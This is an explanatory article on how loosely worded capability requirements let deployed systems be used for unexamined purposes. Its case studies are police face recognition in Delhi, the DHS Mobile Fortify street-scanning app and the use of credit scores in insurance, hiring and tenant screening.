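# Underspecified capability requirements and unintended uses of deployed AI systems

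## What an underspecified capability requirement is

An underspecified capability requirement is a statement of what an AI system must be able to do that does not specify on whom, with what data or for which decision people may use it. Such statements appear in tenders, privacy reviews, statutes and contracts. They matter because an organisation with approval for a system can later use it in a way that nobody examined and still be within the approved wording. The problem is familiar from face matching, credit scoring and content moderation, and it also arises with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which developers build to serve many purposes.

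A passport gate at a border could meet the requirement that a system "identify persons from images". So could a police tool for finding missing people, or one that officers use to identify protesters they have filmed. The same software might do all three jobs, but the uses differ in nearly everything a reviewer would care about.

| Condition | Passport gate | Missing-person search | Protest |
|---|---|---|---|
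| Who operates the system | Border agency | Missing-persons unit | Public-order police |
| On whom | A traveller who presents a passport | A person found without papers | Everyone in view |
| Input data | A photograph taken at the gate | A photograph taken at a shelter or hospital | Footage from street cameras |
| Reference data | The photograph in the passport | Photographs supplied by families | Police records |
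| Setting | Border checkpoint | Shelter or hospital | Public square |
| Decision | Open the gate or call an officer | Contact a family | Stop, question or record someone |

### The terms

The phrase "identify persons from images" is a capability requirement. A use description states one use in full, with every row of the table filled in for a single column. An unspecified condition is any row that the approved wording leaves blank. The approval is the decision that lets someone use the system, and it can be a procurement, a privacy review, a conformity assessment (a check against legal product requirements), a statute or a signed contract. The provider develops and supplies the system, and the deployer uses it. These are often different organisations, so the engineers who know what they built the system for may not help choose its next use.

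*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, treats capability as one of five components of a use, along with domain, purpose, AI user and AI subject. Its coders begin with a short phrase such as "identify faces in CCTV footage", which doesn't specify who is watching or why. They assign a general-purpose system the domain in which someone used it, so invented citations in a court filing fall under the administration of justice. Much of the use description for such a system can only come from the deployer.

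In *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) built a machine-readable vocabulary for recording AI use cases together with their risks because, they argue, risk depends on context. They add that a system, its components and its context may all change quickly, so a use description needs to be kept up to date. The EU AI Act requires something close to such a description when it ties a system to its intended purpose, which includes "the specific context and conditions of use" (quoted in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, 2026).

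The table separates input data from reference data because the operator of a matching system can change whom it finds by replacing one list of photographs with another, without touching its code.

### Kinds of ambiguity

Researchers in requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out and writes down what a system must do, have studied loose wording for decades. *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements* (Massey, Rutledge and colleagues, 2014) sorts it into six kinds: lexical, syntactic, semantic and referential ambiguity, vagueness, and incompleteness. A few of these account for most of the loose wording in capability requirements.

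A capability requirement may be underspecified because one of its words has two senses. To "identify" a traveller can mean to confirm that the face matches one passport photograph, or to find out who a stranger is by searching many photographs. A requirement may also set a vague threshold. Matching faces "accurately" or flagging "high-risk" applicants leaves borderline cases, as does "Fred is tall", an example from Massey and colleagues. Or a requirement may omit its scope. US rules on electronic health records called for letting "certain users" adjust the warnings about drug interactions, without stating which users.

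*Taming Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements* (Kamsties and Paech, 2000) adds a category that fits this subject better than any of these. It calls a requirement general when one broad meaning covers all its readings, there are no borderline cases, and the author could make it precise. "Identify persons from images" is general. It clearly covers scanning a protest, and a reader who checks the sentence for unclear language will find nothing wrong, even though the words cover too much. Kamsties and Paech also report that most ambiguities in the documents they examined came from the project's setting, not the language. One of their examples is a bank that waives its monthly charge for customers who keep a minimum balance. The sentence is good English, but a programmer cannot tell whether the balance must hold every day or on average over the month.

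Loose wording is common even where much depends on it. Massey and colleagues gave 17 graduate students of technology and policy 104 lines of the health-records rules. In 50 minutes the students marked an average of about 33 ambiguities each, though they did not agree strongly on their number or kind. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a newer method, in which software translates each requirement into formal logic several times and flags those where the translations disagree. It flagged 12 of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine, and none after a round of clarification. In one pair, the ranges "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres a minute both included 200. Engineers can therefore remove a good deal of ambiguity with little effort. But the method detects sentences with competing readings, so it could miss a general requirement, which has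 a single broad reading.

An ambiguity does harm only when people act on different readings of it. In *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements*, Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2011) showed computing professionals sentences in which a pronoun could refer to more than one thing. One sentence described a schema that models a system's behaviour "when it is in manual override mode". Seven of 13 readers took "it" to be the schema, and six took it to be the behaviour. Another sentence had just as many grammatical possibilities, but every reader chose the same one. Yang and colleagues call the first kind of ambiguity nocuous and the second innocuous, and conclude that ambiguity depends on both the text and its readers. People who understand a requirement differently may all sign the same document, and they can't tell that they disagree until they act on it.

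### How an unexamined use comes to count as approved

The harm from an underspecified capability requirement comes about in five ordinary steps.

1. A buyer, a legislator or a provider describes a capability: the system shall identify persons from images.
2. A reviewer imagines one use, say the passport gate, and assesses that use.
3. The reviewer approves the wording. The use that the reviewer had in mind does not go into the file.
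4. A deployer sets an unspecified condition differently, for instance by loading another list of reference photographs or by pointing the cameras at a square.
5. Nobody carries out a fresh review, because the new use still satisfies the approved wording.

This sequence can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003), in *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, describe what probably happens at the second step as unconscious disambiguation, in which a reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind as the only one. They also note that two parties to an ambiguous contract can act in conflicting ways while each feels sure of having followed it exactly. At the fourth step, Kamsties and Paech observe, a developer who notices a gap may assume that the author left it on purpose and fill it as seems best. Only the author knows whether the gap was deliberate,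 and the author has often moved on to other work.

This evidence concerns programmers and contract parties, not people who review AI systems. Berry and colleagues also support their point about unconscious readings with an expert's list of common causes of failure, not measurements. The comparison still seems fair, since an approval is also a text that one group writes and another acts on. A customer who receives the wrong software will usually notice and complain. The AI case is worse in this respect, because the people in the square have never seen the approval and may not find out that anyone scanned their faces.

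### Function creep and misspecified rules

Scholars of law and surveillance have long called this outcome function creep. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore "contestable" change in a data-processing system's "proper activity", meaning what the system is rightly for. The change is transformative because it is a change in kind, and imperceptible because it looks like a small extension of what the system already does.

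People often welcome new uses of old systems and call them innovation. For Koops, function creep differs because it is "contestable". The change causes concern both for what it is and because those involved have not sufficiently acknowledged it as a transformation that calls for discussion. Calling something function creep is therefore partly a demand for that missing discussion. An underspecified capability requirement makes the discussion easy to avoid, since the old and new uses both fit the same description.

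Kornweitz's *Change as a trace of dominant norms* objects that this treats a normal practice as an exception. It argues that developers build face recognition and similar systems to be repurposed, so a system for controlling access to company grounds can readily become one for tracking attendance or checking for face masks. On this view, powerful parties chose the purpose from which a use "creeps", and nobody can completely limit a system's functions. The objection is a strong one against trying to list every possible use in advance, but less so against asking for a new decision when a use changes. If repurposing is routine, the need for such decisions is more pressing. By Kornweitz's account, Koops proposes something similar, with regular assessment of how a system functions and a duty to argue why a change is in line with what the system is supposed to do.

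A second account, *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, starts from the rule rather than the system. It deals with legal rules that rely on a proxy term, a word or measure that stands in for what the lawmaker wants to achieve. A rule is misspecified when the proxy stops serving that aim. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit" around the Earth. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down on their target before completing a full circle. The missiles did not violate the treaty, because an object is not in orbit until it has gone round at least once, but they allowed a strike from space that American early-warning radar would have missed. In 1979 the Soviets agreed to a ban that expressly named fractional orbital missiles.

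The approved wording of a capability requirement, such as "identify persons from images", is likewise a proxy for the acceptable uses the reviewer wants to permit. Many of the examples in *The Governance Misspecification Problem* involve rules that failed to keep up with technology, but a capability requirement can go wrong without any change in technology, for example when a deployer moves the camera. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* proposes, among other remedies, stating a rule's purpose in its text, although it acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence on whether such clauses work.

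### Other causes, and a test

People may object to how a system is used for reasons unrelated to underspecified wording. A deployer may break clear terms, or lawmakers may openly change the rules. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* recounts how US states first had prescription databases as a tool for prescribers and later passed laws that expressly gave police access. People may dislike that decision, but lawmakers made it and can answer for it. A system may also fail technically, by doing badly at the job the reviewer had in mind.

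Police use of face recognition in Delhi involves nearly all of these, so it helps to tell them apart. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2020), the Delhi High Court directed the use of the technology in January 2018 for one purpose, finding missing children. The Star's *Police use face recognition software as India protests intensify* (2019) relayed Indian press reports, based on unnamed sources, that by December 2019 the police had used the software at a political rally and begun to run protest footage through it. When campaigners asked for the legal basis, the police cited the missing-children ruling but, in the same reply, gave the purpose as matching faces for police investigations. Panoptic's *Delhi Police*, the campaigners' case study, calls this a clear instance of function creep, and the label fits. But the court had named the purpose, so if these accounts are right, the police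 went beyond terms that were already clear, and better drafting would have added little.

The system also failed technically. Panoptic reports that the police put its accuracy at 2 per cent in 2018, and that a year later the figure was below 1 per cent and a government ministry reported that the system could not accurately tell boys from girls. These results would have been a scandal even if the police had searched only for children.

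The unspecified condition appears only later. Under a police order of June 2022, officers may use face recognition to identify "suspected individuals or known criminals", according to The News Minute's *Explained*. This wording specifies whom officers may look for, but not whose faces they may scan to find them, or where. After a protest in New Delhi in July 2026, the police told India's Supreme Court that they had used the system only to find people with criminal records. They counted 2,873 such people at the site in one week, according to Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. In a petition described in The Pioneer's *Plea in SC against Delhi Police's facial recognition usage* (2026), a member of parliament objects that the police extracted and matched protesters' biometric data indiscriminately. Both accounts could be accurate, because the police describe the people they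 were looking for and the petition describes the people they scanned. In August the court issued notice to the central government and the police commissioner, according to Hindustan Times' *SC to test legality of Delhi Police use of facial recognition* (2026).

Each case can be tested by asking whether a fuller use description would have forced a new decision. This means filling in the conditions as the reviewer seems to have understood them, comparing them with what the deployer later did, and judging whether the difference would have sent the deployer back to someone with the power to refuse. A fuller description would not have forced a new decision after the 2018 ruling, because the stated purpose already excluded protests. It would have forced one after the 2022 order, but only as a formality. If that order had specified the setting, scanning a demonstration would have required a new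 order, but the Delhi Police would have written that one too, so a fuller description helps little when the same body approves and deploys the system.

This test is narrow. A new decision need not be a refusal, and a use can be lawful even if nobody decided on it. Courts need to consider more, and *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* proposes that they examine the original legal basis, the nature of the new use, the statutory authority for it, the limits on access and retention, the effect on rights and the arrangements for oversight. The test would also miss some gradual changes. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) describes function creep as expansion "without an explicit decision", and also describes a kind of drift in which a system keeps the same overall role but increasingly favours one side of it. A welfare system might drift from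 supporting claimants to controlling them while its use description remained entirely accurate.

### The case for broad wording

Drafters often leave conditions open knowingly, and for good reasons. Massey and colleagues point out that lawyers may require "reasonable" encryption because a rule that named a particular algorithm might be out of date within a few years. Short rules are also easier to follow and enforce. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* grants that "no vehicles in the park" is a better rule than one against unreasonably annoying or endangering visitors, even though it will sometimes prohibit things it shouldn't. Yang and colleagues say that ordinary language has the benefits of leaving room for later negotiation and not fixing too much too early.

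Broad wording also leaves room for good uses that nobody foresaw. Kornweitz gives the example of researchers who examined a system that scored patients' health risks. The system used the cost of past care as a stand-in for need, and because less money had been spent on Black patients, it rated them healthier than equally sick white patients. The researchers found this by analysing the scores by race, which the system wasn't designed for, and Kornweitz counts their work as a beneficial repurposing. The example is slightly awkward because they were auditing the system rather than using it to decide treatment, but a strict list of permitted uses might well have excluded their analysis.

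Fixing more conditions in a requirement also creates more work, because a deployer may have to seek approval again when one of them changes, even though most changes of camera or database are harmless. Checking the text carefully takes work too. Kamsties and Paech found that practitioners ignore long style guides, and that asking several people to interpret each requirement is feasible only for small sets. But according to Berry and colleagues, correcting an error after a system is in use costs about 200 times as much as correcting it in the specification. That ratio comes from software faults, and there is no reason to expect the same number for approvals, though a police force that has built its routines around a tool will not give it up easily.

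How much to leave open should therefore depend on the stakes. Yang and colleagues suggest tolerating less ambiguity in high-risk fields and more where people can correct a misunderstanding early, and the same rule of thumb would suit approvals. It also helps to separate the gaps a drafter knows about from those nobody has noticed, a distinction Massey and colleagues take from earlier work on requirements. A drafter who wants latitude on the setting can write "in any public place", so that the reviewer has to think about the protest before signing.

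## Border face matching used on city streets

Since about June 2025, US immigration agents have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan the faces of people they meet in the street. The app relies on a face-matching service that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) built to check travellers entering and leaving the country. CBP agents use the app, as do agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people in the interior. Both agencies belong to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), so one department wrote the approvals, ran the software and acted on the matches.

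Much of the public record comes from plaintiffs suing DHS. *Illinois v Trump Administration* (2026), a complaint filed in January by the State of Illinois and the City of Chicago, concerns immigration enforcement in and around Chicago. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit in Washington, sued in July with three women who had been observing immigration agents at work. EPIC's *Complaint* (2026) focuses on the surveillance of protesters. Both complaints quote government documents at length, and those quotations are good evidence of what DHS approved, but the complaints' accounts of what agents did on the street are allegations.

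### How the app works

Congress directed DHS to create a biometric system for recording entries and exits, and CBP responded with the Traveler Verification Service (TVS). At airports, seaports and land crossings, TVS compares a new photograph of a traveller with photographs the government already holds from passports, visas, earlier border inspections and other encounters. According to the State of Illinois and City of Chicago, US citizens could decline to take part, and CBP deleted the photographs of those who took part once it had verified their identity.

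Mobile Fortify makes this service available on an agent's phone. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* and Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* describe the procedure from an internal DHS document:

1. An agent photographs a person's face, and the app sends the picture to TVS.
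2. If TVS finds no match, the agent can capture the person's fingerprints with the phone's camera. The app compares them with IDENT, the government's largest store of biometric records.
3. DHS keeps a record of the encounter for 15 years, whether or not the app found a match.

A match brings up details such as the person's name, nationality and any deportation order, according to Reason's *Don't want ICE to scan your face* (2025). Illinois and Chicago say the app also draws on a Border Patrol database of seizures and apprehensions, and they allege that agents had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times by January 2026. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported from federal records that the government databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images.

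Some of the people whom agents scanned were US citizens. According to the State of Illinois and City of Chicago, two agents stopped and questioned Jesus Gutierrez as he walked home from a gym in Chicago. He told them he was a citizen but had no identification with him. They handcuffed him in their car, scanned his face and then accepted that he was a citizen. In October 2025, Border Patrol agents stopped two teenagers on bicycles near a high school in Aurora, west of Chicago. One, a 16-year-old, said he was a citizen but did not have his school card with him, and an agent asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?" Both Gutierrez and the teenager could have declined to be photographed at an airport gate.

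### What the approvals left open

DHS had three documents relevant to such a scan. In November 2018, CBP published a 49-page privacy impact assessment of TVS, combining its reviews of earlier trials. A public notice from 2012 covers the Automated Targeting System (ATS), where DHS stores and searches data about travellers and cargo and keeps the records of street scans. DHS wrote a privacy threshold analysis for the app itself in February 2025, a shorter internal document that officials use to decide whether a system needs a full assessment. It became public because reporters requested it under freedom of information law, according to 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*.

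The table sets out the main conditions in each text, as the two complaints describe or quote them.

| Condition | TVS assessment (2018) | ATS notice (2012) | Mobile Fortify analysis (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates the system | CBP | CBP, which may share records with other agencies | ICE agents and officers |
| On whom | Arriving and departing travellers | Nine categories of people, including passengers, crew and importers | Anyone agents encounter, and that person's associates |
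| Setting | Air, land and sea ports | Chiefly travel and trade across the border | Not limited |
| Decision | Confirm who a traveller is | Choose people and cargo for further checks, or help enforce any DHS law | Identify people whom the government can deport |

The TVS assessment comes closest to a full use description, and it could not be read as permission to photograph pedestrians. However, it seems not to have restricted access to the matching service. The safeguards applied to photographs that CBP took at the border, but the service can also process photographs taken elsewhere. Illinois and Chicago describe no term that addressed this. If there was none, DHS could connect a new app to the service without breaking any promise it had made to travellers.

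The notice for ATS matters more, because US law attaches consequences to it. Congress passed the Privacy Act of 1974 after the Watergate scandal and a decade of argument over a national data bank. EPIC sets out four of its rules:

- An agency may keep information about a person only if it is relevant and necessary to a purpose that a statute or a presidential order requires.
- For each system of records, the agency must publish a notice with the categories of people and records it covers, and every routine use with its purpose. A system of records is any group of records that staff can look up by a name or another identifier, and a photograph counts as an identifier.
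- Before using the records in a new way, the agency must give 30 days' notice and let the public comment.
- The agency may not record how people exercise their rights to speech and assembly, with a few exceptions. One covers records that are pertinent to an authorised law enforcement activity.

These rules come close to requiring a use description, but the agency chooses how to word the purpose. In the 2012 notice, DHS said it designed ATS to assess the risks posed by international travellers and shipments. It listed purposes such as preventing terrorism and enforcing border and trade law, then added a catch-all, to "otherwise assist in the enforcement of the laws enforced or administered by DHS".

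Immigration law applies everywhere in the country, so on its own the last phrase covers a teenager on a bicycle in Aurora as well as an airline passenger. It also weakens the rule that an agency must give notice of new uses, because with a purpose this wide the agency can argue that no kind of enforcement is new. A lawyer could reasonably read "otherwise" more narrowly, as meaning other work related to borders and trade, because the phrase ends a list about those subjects, most of the statutes that DHS cited as its authority concern them, and the categories of people include passengers, crew and importers. In Kamsties and Paech's terms, the phrase is general and not vague, and a reviewer in 2012 who had travellers in mind would have had no reason to question it.

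DHS had begun to expand the use of ATS before the app existed. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update* explains that ATS uses data from many source systems and sometimes keeps the official record, sometimes only a copy or a pointer. According to EPIC, a December 2019 addition describes how agents can upload a photograph and search ATS by face, as they would by name or social security number. The pictures they search include ordinary travellers' passport photographs. DHS had last revised the public notice for ATS seven years earlier.

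In the app's own threshold analysis, DHS considered whom agents could scan and chose to include a very wide range of people. The 2012 notice, by contrast, may have been written without any thought of street scans. The analysis allows a scan when agents "encounter an individual or associates of that individual", without requiring suspicion or specifying a place. The stated purpose is to identify people who are removable from the United States, yet agents may collect information "regardless of citizenship or immigration status", and DHS acknowledged that some photographs would be of citizens.

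DHS did not follow the analysis with a full review of the app. EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) notes that the analysis lists a privacy impact assessment as required. ICE has not published one. Instead, according to Biometric Update, it has pointed to a May 2019 assessment of another system, the Enforcement Integrated Database.

ICE has since applied the same reasoning to local police. In 2026 it planned a related app, TFM, that would let local officers it has deputised photograph faces for immigration enforcement. ICE's privacy office marked the threshold analysis "sufficient currently" and granted coverage for three years unless the collection or use of personal information changes, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*. The supporting documents include the 2012 ATS notice. Members of Congress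 investigating Mobile Fortify, the earlier app, say it needs its own assessment and notice. The plan changes who operates the system, which is the first condition in any use description, but ICE treated the change as already covered by its existing documents.

### Verification and search

The threshold analysis also contains a simpler ambiguity, in the word "verify". Raw Story's *'Frightening': DHS says people can't refuse scanning by ICE's facial recognition app* quotes its statement that agents will use the app "to verify identity". In biometrics, verification is a one-to-one comparison, like the passport check at a gate. An agent who photographs a stranger usually has no claimed identity to check, so the software has to run a one-to-many search through a stored set of faces, called a gallery. Elsewhere in the analysis, DHS wrote "determine or verify", which covers both tasks.

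The two tasks differ greatly in how often they produce errors. Face-matching software turns each face into a string of numbers, scores how similar two strings are and reports a match when the score passes a threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that pass the threshold. If every comparison has the same chance of error, the expected number of false matches in a search is the false match rate multiplied by the number of faces in the gallery.

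If the false match rate were one in a million (an illustrative figure, not a measurement of Mobile Fortify or TVS), a single comparison at a passport gate would have a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. Searching a gallery of 300 faces, roughly the passengers on one large aircraft, would produce about one false match in every 3,300 searches. Searching a gallery of 1.2 billion images would produce 1,200 false matches per search on average. For the larger search to produce false matches as rarely as the smaller one, the rate would have to fall to about one in four trillion.

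This sum leaves a lot out, and most of the omissions make the large search look worse than it would be.

- Operators can set a stricter threshold for a large gallery or show only the highest score. If the person really is in the gallery, the true match will often rank first. The cost of a stricter threshold is that the software misses more true matches, especially in poor photographs.
- The figure of 1.2 billion counts images, and one person may appear in several of them. The 1,200 false matches would therefore involve fewer than 1,200 people.
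- A face scan may search only part of the total. The app first sends the photograph to TVS, and the 1.2 billion images are spread over several databases.
- Errors aren't evenly spread. A relative or a badly lit photograph makes a false match more likely, so for some people the sum is too kind.

The two uses also differ in their reference data, which the sum doesn't account for. A traveller at a gate brings the right photograph in the passport, but a person on the street may not be in the gallery, in which case any match is false.

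A reviewer can learn little from a border test about how the system will perform on city streets, even if the software is identical. The seemingly precise requirement "match faces with a false match rate of one in a million" does not specify the size of the gallery. In the example, gallery size alone changes the expected number of errors by a factor of four million.

### Errors and the department's defence

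A false match could lead an agent to mistake a citizen for someone with a deportation order. A coalition of civil liberties groups warned DHS that the risk is greater because ICE often uses photos taken in uncontrolled conditions, according to CADE Project's *Coalition warns DHS that ICE's Mobile Fortify facial recognition app poses serious civil liberties risks*. The incidents that Illinois and Chicago describe raise a different objection. Gutierrez's scan returned the correct result, and the complaint is that agents scanned him at all.

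DHS has a case for the app. It wrote in the threshold analysis that agents do not know a person's citizenship when they first meet, and in its public AI inventory it listed the purpose of *Mobile Fortify* as confirming identities in the field when officers have little information. A quick, accurate check can also help the person stopped. Gutierrez had no papers, and the agents might have held him longer without the scan. But he was already in handcuffs when they photographed him, and the case for the app holds only if the match is reliable, which depends on the gallery and the photograph.

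ICE has also defended collecting information about protesters. In an April 2026 letter to a member of Congress, quoted by EPIC, its acting director wrote that agents had "collected information to identify individuals" in connection with protests directed at ICE operations. In the letter, ICE described the protesters' conduct as potentially obstructing its work and confirmed that it treats information from such encounters as an official government record, even when agents arrest nobody. DHS therefore acknowledges the collection, but whether those people were obstructing ICE's work is disputed.

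Nicole Cleland, one of the women suing with EPIC, says she was following cars she believed were immigration agents', at a safe distance, when they stopped in a Minnesota street in January 2026. A Border Patrol agent walked up, called her by name and told her he had "facial recognition". Three days later DHS revoked her membership of Global Entry, which speeds approved travellers through the border. The notice gave no reason, and she infers that the encounter led to the revocation. If she is right, DHS used face matching from the border on a public road to identify someone watching its agents, then used the result to take away her faster border entry. Neither use falls under the app's stated purpose of finding people whom the government can deport.

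### Deliberate change or loose wording

A change of policy may have mattered more than the wording of old notices. In September 2023 DHS issued Directive 026-11, which set department-wide rules on face recognition. It required tests for bias and required the department's privacy, civil rights and information offices to review every new and existing use. It also forbade staff to take enforcement action based solely on a match and banned "systemic, indiscriminate, or wide-scale monitoring". DHS withdrew the directive in February 2025, on or before the 14th according to the State of Illinois and City of Chicago, and between the 14th and the 19th according to EPIC. That month it also archived a 2016 policy that had limited the personal information its mobile apps could collect. The threshold analysis for Mobile Fortify dates from the same month.

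This sequence supports the view that DHS acted deliberately. The directive would have sent a street-scanning app to three oversight offices for review, however loosely the ATS notice was written, and DHS removed the directive about four months before the launch. The dates do not prove a motive, though, and the directive might have stopped less than critics of its removal suppose, because US citizens could opt out only of uses unrelated to law enforcement, and DHS would surely have classed immigration stops as law enforcement. The three offices reviewing DHS's plans were also part of DHS.

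A deliberate policy change explains the launch better than loose wording does, but it doesn't fully explain why the launch was so quiet. DHS could cancel its own directive at will, but not the Privacy Act, which requires public notice of a new use. To launch the app without a new notice, DHS needed existing documents that could plausibly cover it, and the broad purpose stated in the ATS notice helped provide that cover. As a result, news of the app came from leaked emails, which 404 Media reported in June 2025.

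A narrower notice would probably have forced DHS to make a new decision before storing street scans in ATS. If the notice had limited ATS to people crossing the border, DHS would first have had to publish a revision, wait 30 days and receive comments. It could still have gone ahead, but the process would have brought publicity and some delay, and given opponents a definite decision to challenge in court. Better drafting would have achieved less in Delhi, because DHS was bound by a statute and the agency there was not.

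Illinois and Chicago argue that Congress has allowed DHS to collect biometric data only from certain groups, such as visa applicants and people at ports of entry, and from immigrants elsewhere only after removal proceedings have begun. If a court agreed, street scans of people not in such proceedings would be unlawful regardless of how DHS worded its notices.

### The lawsuits

No court has decided that point in the Illinois case. The state and city filed their complaint on 12 January 2026, challenging many enforcement practices besides the scans, including roving patrols and warrantless arrests. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* reports that the government asked the court in March to dismiss the complaint, after announcing that it would argue lack of jurisdiction and failure to state a valid claim. District Judge Sara Ellis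 dismissed the complaint on 30 November 2026.

The judge dismissed the case on standing, the requirement that a plaintiff show a real injury that the court can remedy. The dismissal therefore does not decide whether agents may scan people on the street. Many agents had left Illinois by the time of the filing, and she found only "speculation as to possible future alleged misconduct" (quoted in Miller, 2026, *Isabel’s afternoon roundup*). The Chicago Focal's *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026) reports that she also relied on an appeals court ruling that had cast doubt on whether the plaintiffs could obtain an injunction. She added that she did not condone what the administration had done. The state and city have until 1 February 2027 to file again, and she advised them to concentrate on policies that the government is actively enforcing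 and that directly affect their interests.

EPIC's case, filed in California on 24 July 2026, tests the approved wording more directly. Cleland and the other two women allege that DHS made records about them personally, which may help them show the kind of injury that Illinois and Chicago could not. They argue that DHS adopted a secret policy of recording protesters and observers, that no published notice permits it to keep records of people merely for exercising their rights, and that it should have announced the change and invited comments. DHS will probably rely on the exception for law enforcement, given how ICE described the protests in its April letter. Hagens Berman's *Electronic Privacy Information Center et al. v. DHS*, a page by one of the plaintiffs' law firms, listed the case as active after the July filing. To rule on the Privacy Act claims, a judge may have to decide how far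 a purpose written for travellers and cargo extends to protesters and observers on the street.

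## Credit scores used for insurance, hiring and housing

Lenders developed credit scores to decide who should get a loan. In the United States, insurers now use the same borrowing records to set car premiums, employers to choose staff, and landlords to screen tenants. Rona-Tas (2017) calls this off-label use in *The Off-Label Use of Consumer Credit Ratings*, borrowing the term for prescribing a drug for a purpose the regulator has not approved. Unlike street scans with Mobile Fortify, these uses are decades old and mostly open and lawful, so researchers have had time to measure whether a tool that works for one purpose also works for another.

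### What a credit score estimates

A credit score estimates how likely a person is to default within a fixed period. For conventional scores, the period is eight quarters and a default is a payment on any debt that is at least 90 days late, according to *Credit Scores* (2024).

To build a score, developers take the credit files of past borrowers as they stood on some date, note who defaulted in the following two years, and find the formula that best connects the two. Rona-Tas names logistic regression as the most common type:

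p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Here p is the estimated chance of default, each x is a fact in the file, such as the number of late payments, and each b is a weight that the developers calculate from data on past borrowers. They then convert p into a number on a scale such as 300 to 850, where a higher number means lower risk.

Developers of credit scores choose the weights that best predict missed loan payments. Those weights might also predict car crashes or theft at work, but somebody would have to check, because the developers don't use data on either to choose them.

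That check is easy to skip when the capability requirement is to "assess risk" or "assess reliability", without specifying what kind of risk or reliability. *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?* (Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison, 2021) reports that credit bureaus and screening firms market credit reports as information about an applicant's character, financial prudence or risk of committing fraud. Several kinds of buyer can then use the same file, although they want to predict different things.

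| Who uses the file | What they usually get | What they want to predict | Who fits a formula to that outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | Credit report and score | Default on a loan | Score developers, using past loans |
| Car insurer | Insurance score | Insurance claims | Score developers or insurers, using past claims |
| Landlord | Credit report, credit score or tenant score | Unpaid rent and other trouble | Some tenant-screening firms |
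| Employer | Credit report | Theft or poor work | Usually nobody |

US employers receive an applicant's standard credit report, minus the date of birth, but no credit score. A hiring manager sees the late payments and debts and decides what they imply about the applicant.

### The same cut-off for borrowers and tenants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and another 1,000 apply to rent flats. The lender and the landlord each reject the 160 applicants who score below 600. The score separates defaulters from other borrowers well but barely separates bad tenants from good ones.

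| Invented figures | Loan applicants | Flat applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Would default, or be bad tenants | 100 | 50 |
| Of these, rejected | 70 | 10 |
| Good applicants rejected | 90 | 150 |
| Bad outcomes if everyone is accepted | 10% | 5% |
| Bad outcomes among those above the cut-off | 3.6% | 4.8% |

The lender rejects 90 people who would have repaid, but cuts the default rate by almost two thirds. The landlord rejects 150 good tenants to avoid ten bad ones, while rejecting 160 applicants at random would have avoided eight.

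A landlord would probably never find out if credit scores didn't help in choosing tenants. Rejected applicants don't move in, so nobody learns how they would have behaved, and about 95 per cent of accepted tenants turn out well with or without the score.

Real scores may do better than this, since someone who has missed loan payments may well miss rent too. Rona-Tas reports this as the landlords' reasoning but cites no test of it. Landlords can also buy tenant scores, and the credit bureau TransUnion makes one by changing the weights in its credit models. But the screening firms that supply landlords are even more prone to error than credit bureaus. In New York State, a tenant who withholds rent in a dispute and wins the right to keep 90 per cent of it still has a court judgment on file for the other 10 per cent.

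### Insurance premiums

Car insurance provides the best evidence for using credit data outside lending. Developers of insurance scores start from credit files but fit a new formula to past claims, so the scores predict the outcome the insurer pays for. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, introduced the first modern insurance score in 1993, and by 2007 the 15 largest US car insurers all used such scores.

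Congress ordered an inquiry in 2003, which led to the Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007). The commission's economists studied 1.4 million policies from 2000 and 2001, using data from five insurers that together had 27 per cent of the market. They divided customers into ten equal groups by score and compared what the insurers paid out for each group.

- For damage to other people's property, insurers paid nearly twice as much on policies in the lowest-scoring tenth as in the highest. The ratio was still 1.7 after the economists allowed for age, driving history and other standard factors.
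- For most types of cover, low scorers cost more because they had more claims, not larger ones.
- If insurers used scores, 59 per cent of customers would pay less, with a median cut of 13 per cent. The other 41 per cent would pay more, with a median rise of 16 per cent. The economists calculated these changes from predicted claims, because they could not tell which premiums in the data already reflected scores.
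- Average predicted costs would rise by 10 per cent for African Americans and 4.2 per cent for Hispanics. They would fall by 1.6 per cent for non-Hispanic whites and 4.9 per cent for Asians.

The economists then tested whether the scores were just a stand-in for race. When they added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to the model, the scores still predicted claims, including within minority groups. They estimated that the stand-in effect accounted for only 1.1 percentage points of the 10 per cent rise for African Americans. So the scores measure something besides race, though African Americans would still pay more on average. The economists also tried to build a score that predicted claims as well with smaller gaps between groups, but could not.

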